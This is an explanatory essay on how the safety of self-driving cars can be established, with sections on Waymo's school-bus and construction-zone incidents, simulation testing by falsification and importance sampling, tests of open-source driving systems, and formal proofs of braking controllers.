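The school-bus fault and the construction-zone incidents put people at risk, though neither is known to have injured anyone. In one Austin case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district accused Waymo of "endangering our students while it attempts to implement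 a fix". A passenger whose Waymo sped up through a construction zone in May told CBS News that he had thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo answered criticism over the buses by pointing to its overall record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Taking Waymo's cars off the road might have caused more injuries than it prevented if people had made the same journeys in ordinary cars instead. Human drivers also pass school buses, as five did on 12 January.

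This is a good argument about the total number of injuries, but it doesn't settle who should bear the risk. A child getting off a bus gains little from a low crash rate at junctions if the cars have a fault that shows up around stopped buses. The district had also asked Waymo only to stay away during those hours while it checked the repair, so the company could still have carried passengers for the rest of the day.

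### When trial and error works

The best defence of trial and error is that it has worked on systems that experts expected to fail. Hoare recalled that, twenty years earlier, it had seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. By 1996, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year, and had become more reliable. He also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, in which software errors explained only about ten. Little of this software had been formally proved correct. Hoare's conclusion is more credible because it was awkward for him, as he had spent much of his career on such proofs.

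But he also credited practices other than fixing bugs as they appeared. Engineers reviewed designs before anyone wrote code, planned severe tests in advance, and wrote programs that checked for errors elsewhere in the system. He thought research on proof had helped indirectly, by changing how programmers write and reason about code. When a test fails in the best factories, engineers re-examine the whole production line until they find the root cause, and he wanted programmers to do the same.

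Aviation has improved by fixing failures as they appear. Investigators look for the causes of an accident, including those in training and maintenance, and their recommendations can lead to changes across the industry. The NTSB also intends to make recommendations about the Austin school-bus incidents.

Driverless fleets can apply a lesson faster than airlines can. Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident, and the installation took only 12 days. Fining a human driver for passing a school bus improves one driver at best, while a single incident can improve thousands of driverless cars, and every car the company builds afterwards, if engineers find the right cause.

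Trial and error works well when errors do little harm. Hoare described programs that check a telephone exchange's records and reset any suspicious entry to a safe value. These programs lengthened the average time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months, though they occasionally lost some data. Telephone users don't notice the loss, but Hoare warned that the same method would cause aircraft to crash if it were used in air traffic control.

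Engineers also need feedback soon enough to act on it before the next failure. The second Boeing 737 Max crashed less than five months after the first, before the company had corrected the control system. Engineers also need to be able to repeat a failure, both to find the cause and to check the repair. Waymo's engineers could identify the August fault because it kept happening. A fault that appears once in a billion miles may leave them with a single recording and several plausible explanations. Hoare thought proof was most useful for timing errors, which can escape tests for years and then cause a failure that costs millions.

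Much of driving meets these conditions. If a car brakes too sharply or blocks a junction, the mistake usually does little harm, happens often and shows up in the car's recordings. Fatal crashes meet almost none of the conditions. Engineers can partly get around this problem by treating near misses as failures, as Waymo did when it repaired the school-bus fault before any child was hurt. This works only if a dangerous fault usually produces near misses before it kills someone, and somebody notices them in time.

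## Can simulation and deliberately hard tests make up for too few miles?

In a simulator, engineers can stage a dangerous moment, change one detail and run it again without hurting anyone. Simulating ordinary driving wouldn't help much, though, because crashes would be as rare as they are on the road. Testers therefore make the simulated conditions harder than real ones, mainly in two ways. *Falsification* searches for any conditions that make the system fail. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions common, then corrects the results to estimate how often the system would fail in normal use. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe both as methods of black-box testing in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

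### Searching for a crash

Falsification needs a score for how close each run came to breaking a requirement, because a pass or fail result doesn't show which conditions to try next. Fainekos (2017), in *Specification guided testing and verification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls this score *robustness*. It is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size is the distance from the borderline. The search is then an optimisation problem, in which a program keeps changing the conditions to make the score as low as possible.

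For the braking car, the obvious score is the distance left between the car and the obstacle. The car begins to brake *v*²/10 metres away and needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, so it has *v*²/10 − *v*²/2*a* metres to spare. A search program works without this formula, using only the scores of the runs it has tried.

| Speed (m/s) | Deceleration the tyres allow (m/s²) | Distance to spare (m) |
|---|---|---|
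| 20 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −4.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.04 |

Starting from the first row, a program that lowers the tyre grip finds a crash two rows later. Lowering the speed also reduces the score, but a program that does this instead ends up with a car crawling along a dry road and stopping 4 centimetres from the obstacle. On dry tarmac the score never falls below zero at any speed, so changing the speed alone can't cause a crash, even though the small gap makes one seem close.

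Such dead ends are common. One way out that Corso and colleagues describe is *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the score worse. The probability of accepting it is e<sup>−βΔ</sup>, where Δ is the increase in the score and β is a number the tester can adjust over time. If β is 0.5, the program accepts a change that adds 3 metres to the margin 22% of the time, so it can return to higher speeds and try a different route.

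Falsification can find failures that few people would think to test for. In one of Fainekos's examples, a model of an automatic gearbox should never change from second gear to first and back to second while the throttle and the slope of the road stay constant. The model meets this requirement with a throttle setting of 80 and a gradient of 0.1, but violates it at about 93.9 and 0.245.

The easiest failure to find may be less useful than a more common one. A program looking for the lowest score would choose sheet ice for the braking car, although ordinary rain is far more common and is enough to cause a crash. Testers can penalize unlikely conditions so that the program looks for the most probable failure, but then they need some idea of how likely each condition is, which plain falsification doesn't require.

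### When the search finds nothing

A single failure proves that the simulated system can fail. If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe, or the search may not have tested the conditions that cause one.

Robustness scores give more information than a list of passes. Fainekos gives a theorem that if a run has a robustness of 15 metres, every motion that stays within 15 metres of it throughout gets the same verdict. The theorem covers similar motions, but similar starting conditions may not produce them. The car that ignores a reading of 17.3 metres per second crashes at that speed but stops with plenty of room at 17.2 and 17.4, so its scores at those two speeds give no warning of the crash. A program that uses those scores to choose tests is no more likely to find 17.3 than one that chooses at random.

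Fainekos says that some search methods are certain to find a failure eventually if the failing conditions make up more than a vanishingly small share of the possibilities. But there is no limit on how long this might take, so a tester who has run a million simulations can't tell whether the next million would find a failure. Searches also become harder as scenarios get longer, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports that falsification often scales poorly to traffic with many road users, and that testers frequently search only a few hand-picked variables instead.

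### Making rare crashes frequent

Falsification can't give a failure rate, because the program picks the conditions for being dangerous. Importance sampling also uses dangerous conditions, but it keeps track of how much more common they are in the simulator than on the road. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* on the road, and *q*(*x*) their probability in the simulator. After *N* runs, the estimated chance of failure is

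(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the runs that failed.

The ratio *p*/*q* is the run's weight. If the simulator makes some conditions 1,000 times as common as in reality, each failure in those conditions counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the braking car meets a slippery road in one stop out of 10,000, crashes in half of those stops, and never crashes otherwise. Its true chance of crashing is one in 20,000 per stop. A simulation of 1,000 ordinary stops has a 95% chance of producing no crashes.

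Now suppose the testers make half the simulated roads slippery. In 1,000 stops they should see about 250 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, which is one in 20,000 stops. With 95% confidence, this estimate will be within about 11% of the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need 6.7 million stops to be as accurate.

Corso and colleagues show that if the simulator produced only failures, each in proportion to its real probability, every estimate would be exactly right. But setting up such a simulator requires already knowing the probability of failure, so in practice testers look for failures first and use them to choose *q*.

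*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alternative called *subset simulation*, which breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Testers might first estimate how often the car stops with less than 10 metres to spare, then how often those runs end with less than 5 metres, and so on. If there are six steps and each has a one in ten chance, the final event has a one in a million chance.

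If testers don't weight scenarios by how likely they are on real roads, the resulting pass rate is a poor guide to how a car will perform there. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, trained a simulated pedestrian to walk in ways that made a car behave unsafely, then calculated the share of scenarios the car handled correctly. The scenarios get harder as the pedestrian is trained, so the pass rate can fall even though the car hasn't changed. Their method is a reasonable way to find a car's weaknesses, but its pass rate doesn't estimate how often the car would pass on a real street.

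### How the estimate can go wrong

Suppose the braking car also has a fault that causes a crash in one dry stop out of 10,000. The true chance of a crash is then about three in 20,000. Only about 500 of the 1,000 runs with half the roads slippery are dry, so there is a 95% chance that none of them reveals the fault. The testers would report one in 20,000, a third of the true figure, and still claim to be within 11% of it.

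If the fault did appear once, they would overestimate instead. A dry run has a weight of about 2, so that one crash would raise the estimate to roughly one in 500. Statisticians call the method *unbiased* because its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. Corso and colleagues recommend treating large weights as a warning that *q* is badly chosen, but in this example the large weight would affect the estimate only after the fault appeared.

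Weights are harder to control in traffic, where conditions change from moment to moment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) calculates a scenario's weight by multiplying the ratios for all its time steps. Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one time step out of 1,000 on the road, and testers raise this to one in ten. Each step without hard braking then has a ratio of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. A scenario with 50 steps and no hard braking has a weight of about 185, so a single crash in it would outweigh all the other results.

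The method in that paper avoids much of this by picking out the vehicle that matters most to the car being tested and changing only that vehicle's behaviour. The others drive normally, so their ratios stay at 1.

### A claimed speed-up of up to 100,000 times

The best-known use of importance sampling for self-driving cars is by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They started from data on how people drive and trained simulated drivers to challenge the car being tested. Most driving is uneventful, and the simulated drivers could learn almost nothing from it about causing a crash, so the team removed the moments that had no bearing on safety and trained only on the rest. Michigan Engineering (2023), which publicised the work, said that test vehicles could encounter more rare events in less time,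 making testing much cheaper.

Feng and colleagues claimed that their environment made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times as efficient. If the same gain applied to deaths, it would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million failure-free miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. The gain is statistically plausible, since even the crude braking example gave a factor of about 6,700. But it applies to estimating the crash rate in simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic.

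If slippery roads are ten times as common as the testers assumed, the braking car's true crash rate is ten times their estimate, and extra runs won't correct the error. Importance sampling relies most on the probabilities of the rare actions that cause crashes. These probabilities have the least evidence behind them, because data on human driving contain plenty of ordinary lane changes but few reckless ones.

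Later work has improved the statistics more than it has solved this problem. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chances of more than 300 rare events in the output of AI models, some as unlikely as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings they could check best. Their comparison of these estimates with probabilities they had worked out independently is good evidence that importance sampling can work for long sequences of choices. But the randomness came from the AI model itself, so they could calculate *p* exactly, which nobody can do for the drivers in a city.

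*Evaluation as Evolution* similarly criticizes work on driving for often assuming simplified probability models, which can make the simulation less realistic. Its method searches directly over road users' paths and penalizes those that depart too far from normal traffic. This should make the failures it finds more plausible, if the model of normal traffic is good.

### How many real miles is a simulated mile worth?

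Li and colleagues cite a 2019 TechCrunch report that Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation. That is about 36 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Sifakis argues that such totals have "no technical value" unless someone explains how the simulated miles correspond to real ones. He wants evidence that the simulation covers the road types, traffic conditions and weather that cars will meet. For example, 10 billion simulated miles on dry roads would not reveal the braking car's wet-road flaw.

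He is right about bare totals. Importance sampling partly answers his objection, because its weights determine exactly how much each simulated run should count. But the weights are correct only if *p* is, and they don't correct errors in the simulator's physics. If the simulator uses a wet-road deceleration of 5.5 metres per second squared when the real figure is 4, the braking car will stop safely on every wet road in the simulation.

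Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested four open-source driving systems and found unrealistic assumptions about how quickly the cars could accelerate and brake. Their simulator also gave the driving software a ready-made description of its surroundings, so the tests couldn't reveal a failure to notice a cyclist. Simulated roads can be unrepresentative too. According to their 2025 paper, the ten maps supplied with Carla, a widely used driving simulator, include only two roundabouts in total, so random routes will seldom test a car on one.

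Engineers can reduce the gap between simulation and reality by simulating less. Feng and colleagues tested a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware on motorway and city test tracks, while a computer added virtual traffic. The testers didn't have to model the tyres, brakes and steering because these were real, but the other drivers were still simulated.

Another way to relate simulated miles to real ones is to check whether the simulator can predict results already known from the road. A simulator would deserve more trust if it reproduced Waymo's very different reductions in junction and rear-end crashes without being tuned to match them. It could still be wrong about fatal crashes, which are too rare to check this way.

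The gap between simulation and reality matters less for falsification, since engineers can try to reproduce a simulated crash on a test track. If the real car also crashes or comes close, the simulator's realism no longer matters.

### Tests that are too easy, and tests nobody could pass

A realistic simulation can still give misleading results if the tests are badly chosen. Li and colleagues call it *false acceptance* when a car passes a test by luck and *false rejection* when it fails a test that no car could have passed.

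They illustrate false acceptance with a car that has to merge onto a main road where another vehicle has priority. The two can collide only if both are within some distance *d* of the merging point at the same time. If the car starts at distance *x*<sub>e</sub> with speed *v*<sub>e</sub>, and the other vehicle at distance *x*<sub>a</sub> with speed *v*<sub>a</sub>, and neither changes speed, this requires

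|*x*<sub>e</sub>/*v*<sub>e</sub> − *x*<sub>a</sub>/*v*<sub>a</sub>| ≤ *d*/*v*<sub>e</sub> + *d*/*v*<sub>a</sub>.

At equal speeds, this simplifies to |*x*<sub>e</sub> − *x*<sub>a</sub>| ≤ 2*d*. So if *d* is 5 metres and the starting distances differ by more than 10 metres, the car gets through safely even if it doesn't respond to the other vehicle. If testers chose both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that never responded would pass 81% of the tests.

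Li and colleagues therefore want tests in which the car will fail unless it changes its speed. They also think that published figures for incidents per mile may be superficial, since a car can drive a long way without meeting any conflict. This criticism is fair for a short trial but less so for a large fleet. A car that merges without looking will sometimes pull into the path of another vehicle, and over 271.3 million miles this would raise its crash rate. Human drivers on the same streets also drive most of their miles without a conflict.

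Hard tests can just as easily reject a safe car. If an obstacle appears 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car will hit it, because braking to a stop takes 25 metres even on dry tarmac. The simulated pedestrian that Karunakaran and colleagues trained could move at up to 10 metres per second, about the pace of an Olympic sprinter.

Simulated drivers cause a large share of the crashes in some studies. Li and colleagues collected several counts:

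- Simulated vehicles at constant speed, placed at random, caused all 1,109 crashes that one test method produced.
- With AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous behaviour by other vehicles, they caused 151 of 192.
- With DriveFuzz, a similar program, they caused 10 of 31.
- On a standard set of tests in Carla, 25 of 104 crashes were not the fault of the car being tested.

Crash counts can also include the same failure many times. Another program, DoppelTest, produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct. The other 48 varied only in details that should have made no difference to the car.

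To avoid false rejections, Li and colleagues assume "nominal conditions", in which other road users obey the traffic rules and there are no temporary construction sites. Any failure can then fairly be blamed on the car, but the tests leave out construction zones, which Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into. They also leave out drivers who run stop signs, whom a careful driver can sometimes avoid, so a car could pass every test and still do badly on real streets.

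### Does passing a hard test mean passing an easier one?

Testers concentrate on hard cases partly because they expect a car that handles those to handle easier ones too. Li and colleagues call a driving system *rational* if it meets this expectation, and they checked whether eight open driving systems did. Four of them (Apollo, Autoware, LGSVL and the driving system that comes with Carla) were modular, with separate components for tasks such as planning a route and controlling the car. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) were *end-to-end* systems, in which AI turns sensor data more or less directly into driving decisions.

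In every test, the car had to cross or join the path of an arriving vehicle that had priority and was travelling at the speed limit. A second vehicle stood still on the far side. The car could wait, or go first and stop behind the stationary vehicle. Suppose the car needs 3 seconds to reach the crossing point, arrives at 8 metres per second, and then needs 8 metres to stop. If the speed limit is 15 metres per second, going first is safe only if the arriving vehicle is at least 45 metres away and the stationary one is at least 8 metres beyond the crossing point. Distances of exactly 45 and 8 metres make the hardest test that the car can pass by going first, and increasing either distance makes the test easier.

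They varied these two distances in four types of scenario: merging at a give-way sign, changing lanes, crossing a junction with give-way signs, and crossing a junction with traffic lights. This table shows the failures they recorded.

| Driving system | Merging | Changing lanes | Junction with give-way signs | Junction with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | T 0.8%, C 12.7% | T 29.4%, **I 3.9%** | T 55.4% | T 27.9% |
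| Autoware | T 18.0% | stuck, 4 of 4 | T 61.2% | T 16.7% |
| Carla | T 9.0% | T 17.5%; stuck, 2 of 4 | T 47.5% | stuck, 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | T 31.5% | T 10.5% | T 58.1% | unsafe, 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | T 5.1%, **I 1.7%** | T 12.5%, **I 3.8%** | T 65.5% | T 6.7% |
| MILE | T 9.5% | stuck, 2 of 2 | T 60.3% | T 16.0%, **I 7.3%** |
| Transfuser | T 6.8%, **I 4.2%** | stuck, 2 of 2 | T 71.5% | stuck, 2 of 2 |
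| LMDrive | T 2.5%, **I 4.9%** | stuck, 2 of 2 | unsafe, 2 of 2 | unsafe, 2 of 2 |

T is a *transition failure*, in which the car stops being cautious and goes first when the gap is too small. I is an *irrational failure*, in which it fails an easier test after passing a harder one. C is needless caution, in which it waits although it could safely go. All three are given as percentages of the tests in that scenario. From the stated number of starting positions, a "stuck" car failed to make progress at every pair of distances, and an "unsafe" car failed on safety at every pair. The results for LMDrive at junctions are uncertain because the paper's text describes it as taking the wrong route and reports fewer safety failures than the table.

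Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, five of the eight systems in total, had irrational failures. Where these failures occurred, they affected only 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. Transition failures were far more common, reaching 71.5% for Transfuser at junctions with give-way signs. Li and colleagues suggest that judging the smallest safe gap takes very precise calculation in a situation that seldom comes up.

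Neither kind of percentage is a crash rate, because the tests were concentrated around the smallest safe gaps, which a car on the road would rarely face, and nobody weighted the results by how often each gap occurs.

Hard tests are good at finding transition failures but can miss irrational ones, so transition failures are in one way less troubling for testers. Passing a hard test was still good evidence about easier ones, since the systems seldom failed those. But a tester who relied on that evidence would have missed failures in a few per cent of tests, which is far too many for a manoeuvre that a car performs several times a day.

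Some systems also responded to changes that should have made no difference. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merging point. When the testers added a second vehicle 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. In earlier tests, some driving systems passed a scenario but failed when the testers rotated the whole scene on the map, leaving every distance and speed the same.

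Sifakis cites these experiments when he says that AI driving agents are not rational. This is true of all four end-to-end systems in the study, but four research systems are too few to show the same for AI drivers in general.

### Starting halfway through

Testers also tend to assume that if a system completes a run successfully, it would also succeed starting from any point along that run. For example, a car that stops safely from 30 metres per second slows through 27.5 on the way, so it should also stop safely if it starts at 27.5, at the same distance from the obstacle as when it reached that speed in the first run. Li and colleagues call a system *determinate* if it behaves consistently in this way.

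Only LGSVL was determinate when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it had already slowed to it from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating.

Two runs with the Carla driving system show how this can cause a crash. In the first, the car started 11.05 metres from a junction at 5 metres per second, with another vehicle approaching 27.6 metres away. It accelerated, crossed before the other vehicle and stopped safely. 2.7 metres into that run, the car was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When the testers started a new run from exactly that point, the car accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided.

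A system can fail this check without being dangerous. The braking car fails it because its controller remembers whether it is already braking. On a dry road, the car stops with 15 metres to spare after slowing from 20 metres per second to 10, but with only 3.75 metres to spare if it starts at 10 from the same place. Both stops are safe, but a tester can learn little about the second from the first.

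If a system were both rational and determinate, a few hard tests could replace a great many others. Without these properties, Li and colleagues argue, even checking that a car brakes for an obstacle may take an infinite number of tests. They conclude that current test methods can't provide the guarantees that driving systems need. But the standard they have in mind is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, which is 1/27 of the death rate for human driving in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so a car could fall well short of it and still be safer than a human driver.

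All eight are open systems that the researchers ran in simulation, and none is the software of a commercial robotaxi fleet. So we can't conclude from the results whether Waymo's cars are rational or determinate. Waymo could check both by running the same kind of experiment on its own software, and would then know how well passing a hard test predicts passing easier ones.

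## Can models and proofs predict what tests cannot?

Even after a million test runs of the braking car, a tester still has to infer how it will behave in the next one. With a model of the car, an engineer can sometimes work out how it will behave in every run. The short proof showed that the car stops in time if its tyres can slow it by at least 5 metres per second squared, but it assumed that the controller reacts instantly. Real controllers read their sensors at intervals, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between readings taken a tenth of a second apart.

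Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, allow for this delay. KeYmaera is a program that helps people build proofs about hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden jumps. The car in their example has to stop at or before a stop sign, but the same argument applies to a stationary obstacle.

### Proving that the car can always stop

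Suppose the car is *d* metres from the obstacle and travelling at speed *v*. Its brakes slow it at a rate *b*, its motor speeds it up at a rate *A*, and at most ε seconds pass between one decision and the next. The controller may brake at any time, and may keep the car still once it has stopped. It may accelerate only if the car could still stop before the obstacle after accelerating for ε seconds.

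By the end of that interval, the car would have covered ε*v* + *A*ε²/2 metres and would be travelling at *v* + *A*ε. Stopping from that speed takes

(*v* + *A*ε)²/2*b* = *v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b*)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).

Adding the distance covered while accelerating gives the condition for accelerating:

*v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*) ≤ *d*.

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second and be able to brake at 6 metres per second squared, accelerate at 2, and make a decision every tenth of a second. The first term is then 33.3 metres and the second is 2.7, so the car needs about 36 metres. It may accelerate for one more interval if it is 40 metres from the obstacle, but has to brake if it is 35 metres away.

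This shows that one decision is safe. To show that the car never hits the obstacle, however many decisions it makes, engineers use an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is that the car can still stop in the distance left, or *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d*.

While the car brakes, both sides of this inequality shrink at the same rate, *v* metres per second, so the inequality continues to hold. While the car stands still, neither side changes. If the car accelerates, the condition guarantees that the invariant still holds at the end of the interval. It also holds at every earlier moment, because a shorter burst of acceleration needs less room. The invariant therefore holds through any sequence of decisions. Since *v*²/2*b* can't be negative, *d* can't be either, so the car never passes the point where the obstacle begins.

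The proof covers every starting speed and distance from which the car can stop, and every strength of brakes and motor. With coarse sensors, ten seconds of driving had nearly 10⁵¹ possible sequences of readings. The proof covers all of them, and drives of any length, by checking three kinds of decision.

Attempting the proof would also expose the forgotten line that makes the controller ignore a speed of 17.3 metres per second. At that speed, the controller could let the car keep going when it should brake, so the engineer couldn't complete the proof. But this works only if the model includes the line. If she verified a model without it while the car's program still contained it, the proof would succeed and the car would still crash.

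A failed proof can also be useful. In one example, Quesel and colleagues let the controller accelerate at any time. KeYmaera can't prove that this car is safe, but the unfinished proof contains the missing condition, which is that the brakes must be able to decelerate the car at a rate of at least *v*²/2*d*. KeYmaera also produces a counterexample, in which a car starts 23 metres before the sign at a speed of 986 and is past it a tenth of a second later. If that speed is in metres per second, it is nearly three times the speed of sound. This is too fast for any real car, but the example correctly shows that the model doesn't limit speed.

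### The same proof on a wet road

If rain reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the condition requires about 70 metres instead of 36. A controller that still uses the dry-road figure might accelerate with 36 metres left, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 51 kilometres per hour.

The dry-road proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a car that brakes at 3, so it doesn't predict whether that car will stop or crash.

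Quesel and colleagues extend the proof to wet roads by letting the braking take any value between a minimum and a maximum, and using the minimum in the condition. With a minimum of 3 metres per second squared, the car is safe on wet and dry roads, but has to keep 70 metres clear even when the road is dry. To cover ice, on which it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would have to keep 206 metres clear. A car that always kept this distance would be safe but of little use in a city, so its makers have to decide which conditions to leave out of its operational design domain.

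The proof also depends on the obstacle standing still. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, a 2014 paper on a robot that must avoid obstacles, adds a term for an obstacle that moves at up to *V* metres per second:

*V*(ε + (*v* + *A*ε)/*b*).

The expression in brackets is the time the car might take to stop, including the interval before it brakes. On the dry road, the total is about 3.5 seconds. If a cyclist might be riding towards the car at 5 metres per second, the car needs another 17 metres, or 53 in total, and its sensors must detect the cyclist from at least that far away. If a cyclist can ride faster than the engineers allowed for, the guarantee no longer holds.

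Engineers don't always need to know a quantity exactly. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a braking proof in which an unknown influence weakens the brakes by an amount that varies with position. The proof assumes that the influence never changes by more than a known amount per metre, so engineers can measure it in one place and calculate how strong it could be a little further on.

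Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* defines verification as proving that a specification φ holds for every initial state and every input allowed by the models of the physical machine, its software and its environment. The proof therefore depends on φ and on those models. If the environment model does not include rain, for example, the proof does not cover wet roads.

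A proof can still help predict a failure rate. If the braking proof is correct and its assumptions hold in all but one stop out of 10,000, the car can hit the obstacle in at most one stop out of 10,000. Engineers would still have to measure weather, tyres and brakes to find out how often the assumptions fail, but they wouldn't have to search for hidden faults in the braking logic.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

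Quesel and colleagues show that a badly built model can make a proof worthless. They describe a cruise control that should never let a car exceed a set speed. It accelerates until the car reaches that speed, then stops, and the theorem prover KeYmaera proves that the car never goes faster. But KeYmaera also proves this for a faulty controller that always accelerates. The model lets time pass only while the car is at or below the set speed, so no car in the model can exceed it, whatever the controller does.

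When Quesel and colleagues changed the model so that the car could exceed the set speed, the proof still worked for the good controller and failed for the faulty one. Engineers can use the same check on other controllers by adding a fault on purpose and confirming that the proof then fails.

The specification can be flawed even if the model is accurate. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the requirement never to hit a stationary obstacle, and so does one that brakes too early and is hit by the lorry behind. To rule out the second problem, an engineer has to add the lorry to the environment model and decide how much warning its driver needs.

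### What have engineers verified?

Railways provided an early success. The trade magazine The Engineer reports that Edmund Clarke and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University verified the soundness of the European Train Control System, which handles signalling and train protection, especially on high-speed lines. Clarke had pioneered *model checking*, in which a program examines every state a finite-state system can reach. That method doesn't work for a train, whose position and speed vary continuously, so he and Platzer looked for invariants.

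The researchers also found a flaw in aircraft collision-avoidance manoeuvres, since corrected, that could have caused mid-air collisions. This is good evidence that proof can find dangerous errors in a manoeuvre's design before they cause an accident. The evidence is weaker for whole aircraft or trains, because the researchers verified models of how these vehicles move and follow instructions.

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) reports later proofs that any number of cars can avoid collisions on straight motorways with any number of lanes, and that any number of aircraft can keep a safe distance while circling to avoid each other. But the car proofs assume that every car uses a suitable controller, and they don't cover junctions, pedestrians or cones.

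*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) gives a more recent proof, for a system meant to drive within a lane, without supervision, at up to 100 kilometres per hour. The work came partly from the car industry, since Selvaraj worked at Zenseact, which develops driving software, as well as at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

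They divided the decision-making between two controllers. A *nominal controller* drives the car and can use any method, including machine learning. A much simpler *safety controller* checks each acceleration the nominal controller requests and brakes hard if the request could make it impossible to stop in time. The researchers verified only the safety controller, for any request within set limits. In their first version, the safety controller steps in at exactly the distance derived above.

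They verified five versions and proved that one of them never requires the car to brake farther from an obstacle than two of the others do. This matters because passengers may not accept a car that often brakes hard without good reason. The proof covers every combination of speed, braking strength and decision interval that the model allows, whereas simulations could have compared the versions only in chosen situations.

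The work also showed what the rest of the car has to do. For example, the component that assesses traffic must never report a stopping point that is too close for the car to stop in time. The model assumes the car never rolls backwards, so the guarantee doesn't cover steep, slippery roads where it might. The model also assumes the car carries out each requested acceleration exactly, but real cars respond with delays and disturbances. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend heavily on how well the models describe the deployed system.

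### Why engineers can't prove everything

Proof tools are often used to check whether a system can ever reach a bad state, such as a collision. For hybrid systems in general, this problem is *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. According to Quesel and colleagues, it is not even *semi-decidable*, so even with unlimited time, no program is guaranteed to confirm that every safe system is safe.

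Engineers can still prove that a particular car is safe, as the braking proof shows, but they can't count on a tool to find the proof for them. Fully automatic tools therefore accept only restricted kinds of system. If the only continuous quantities are clocks, for instance, a program can always decide whether the system can reach a bad state. But a clock always runs at the same rate, unlike the speed of a braking car.

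Even when a program can always solve a problem, it may take too long. KeYmaera reduces its proofs to statements about real numbers, and other programs can then decide whether those statements are true. In the worst case, the time these programs need grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If a problem with *n* variables took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, five variables would need about 4.3 billion steps, and ten would need more than 10³⁰⁸.

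This affects how much detail engineers can include in a model. A fuller model of the brakes would include their torque, the car's mass, friction and air resistance, which adds five variables. Quesel and colleagues instead assume that braking lies somewhere between a minimum and a maximum, which adds only one. The simpler model still covers the real brakes if their strength always stays within that range, though the car may have to keep a larger safety margin than necessary.

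People also have to do much of the work. Selvaraj and colleagues found their invariants by hand, and expected more realistic models to require more effort. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, says that the methods required for critical systems are practical only for small systems, with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Automatic tools generally have to analyse a model of the whole system, because researchers haven't found a practical way to derive a system's properties automatically from those of its parts. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, put the software in an autonomous vehicle at hundreds of millions of lines, about a thousand times the size of the systems Sifakis describes.

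Once engineers have a proof, though, repeating it may take little effort. In *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, Regehr predicts that the main attraction of formal verification will eventually be lower costs rather than fewer defects, because engineers could quickly verify a program again after each change. In a comment below the article, he says he had heard that nightly verification had largely replaced day-to-day testing for many developers at Centaur, a processor company. This account is second-hand, and a processor is easier to specify than a car. But quick re-verification would be valuable for driving software, because every update weakens the evidence from miles driven with the old version, while a repeated proof applies in full to the new one.

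### What could AI-written proofs change?

AI systems that write proofs could further reduce the work of verification. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI system, because a separate program can check every step of a formal proof by fixed rules. A bad suggestion for an invariant would waste some computing time but couldn't lead to a false theorem unless the checker had a fault. Invariants are well suited to this approach because they are hard to find but much easier to check.

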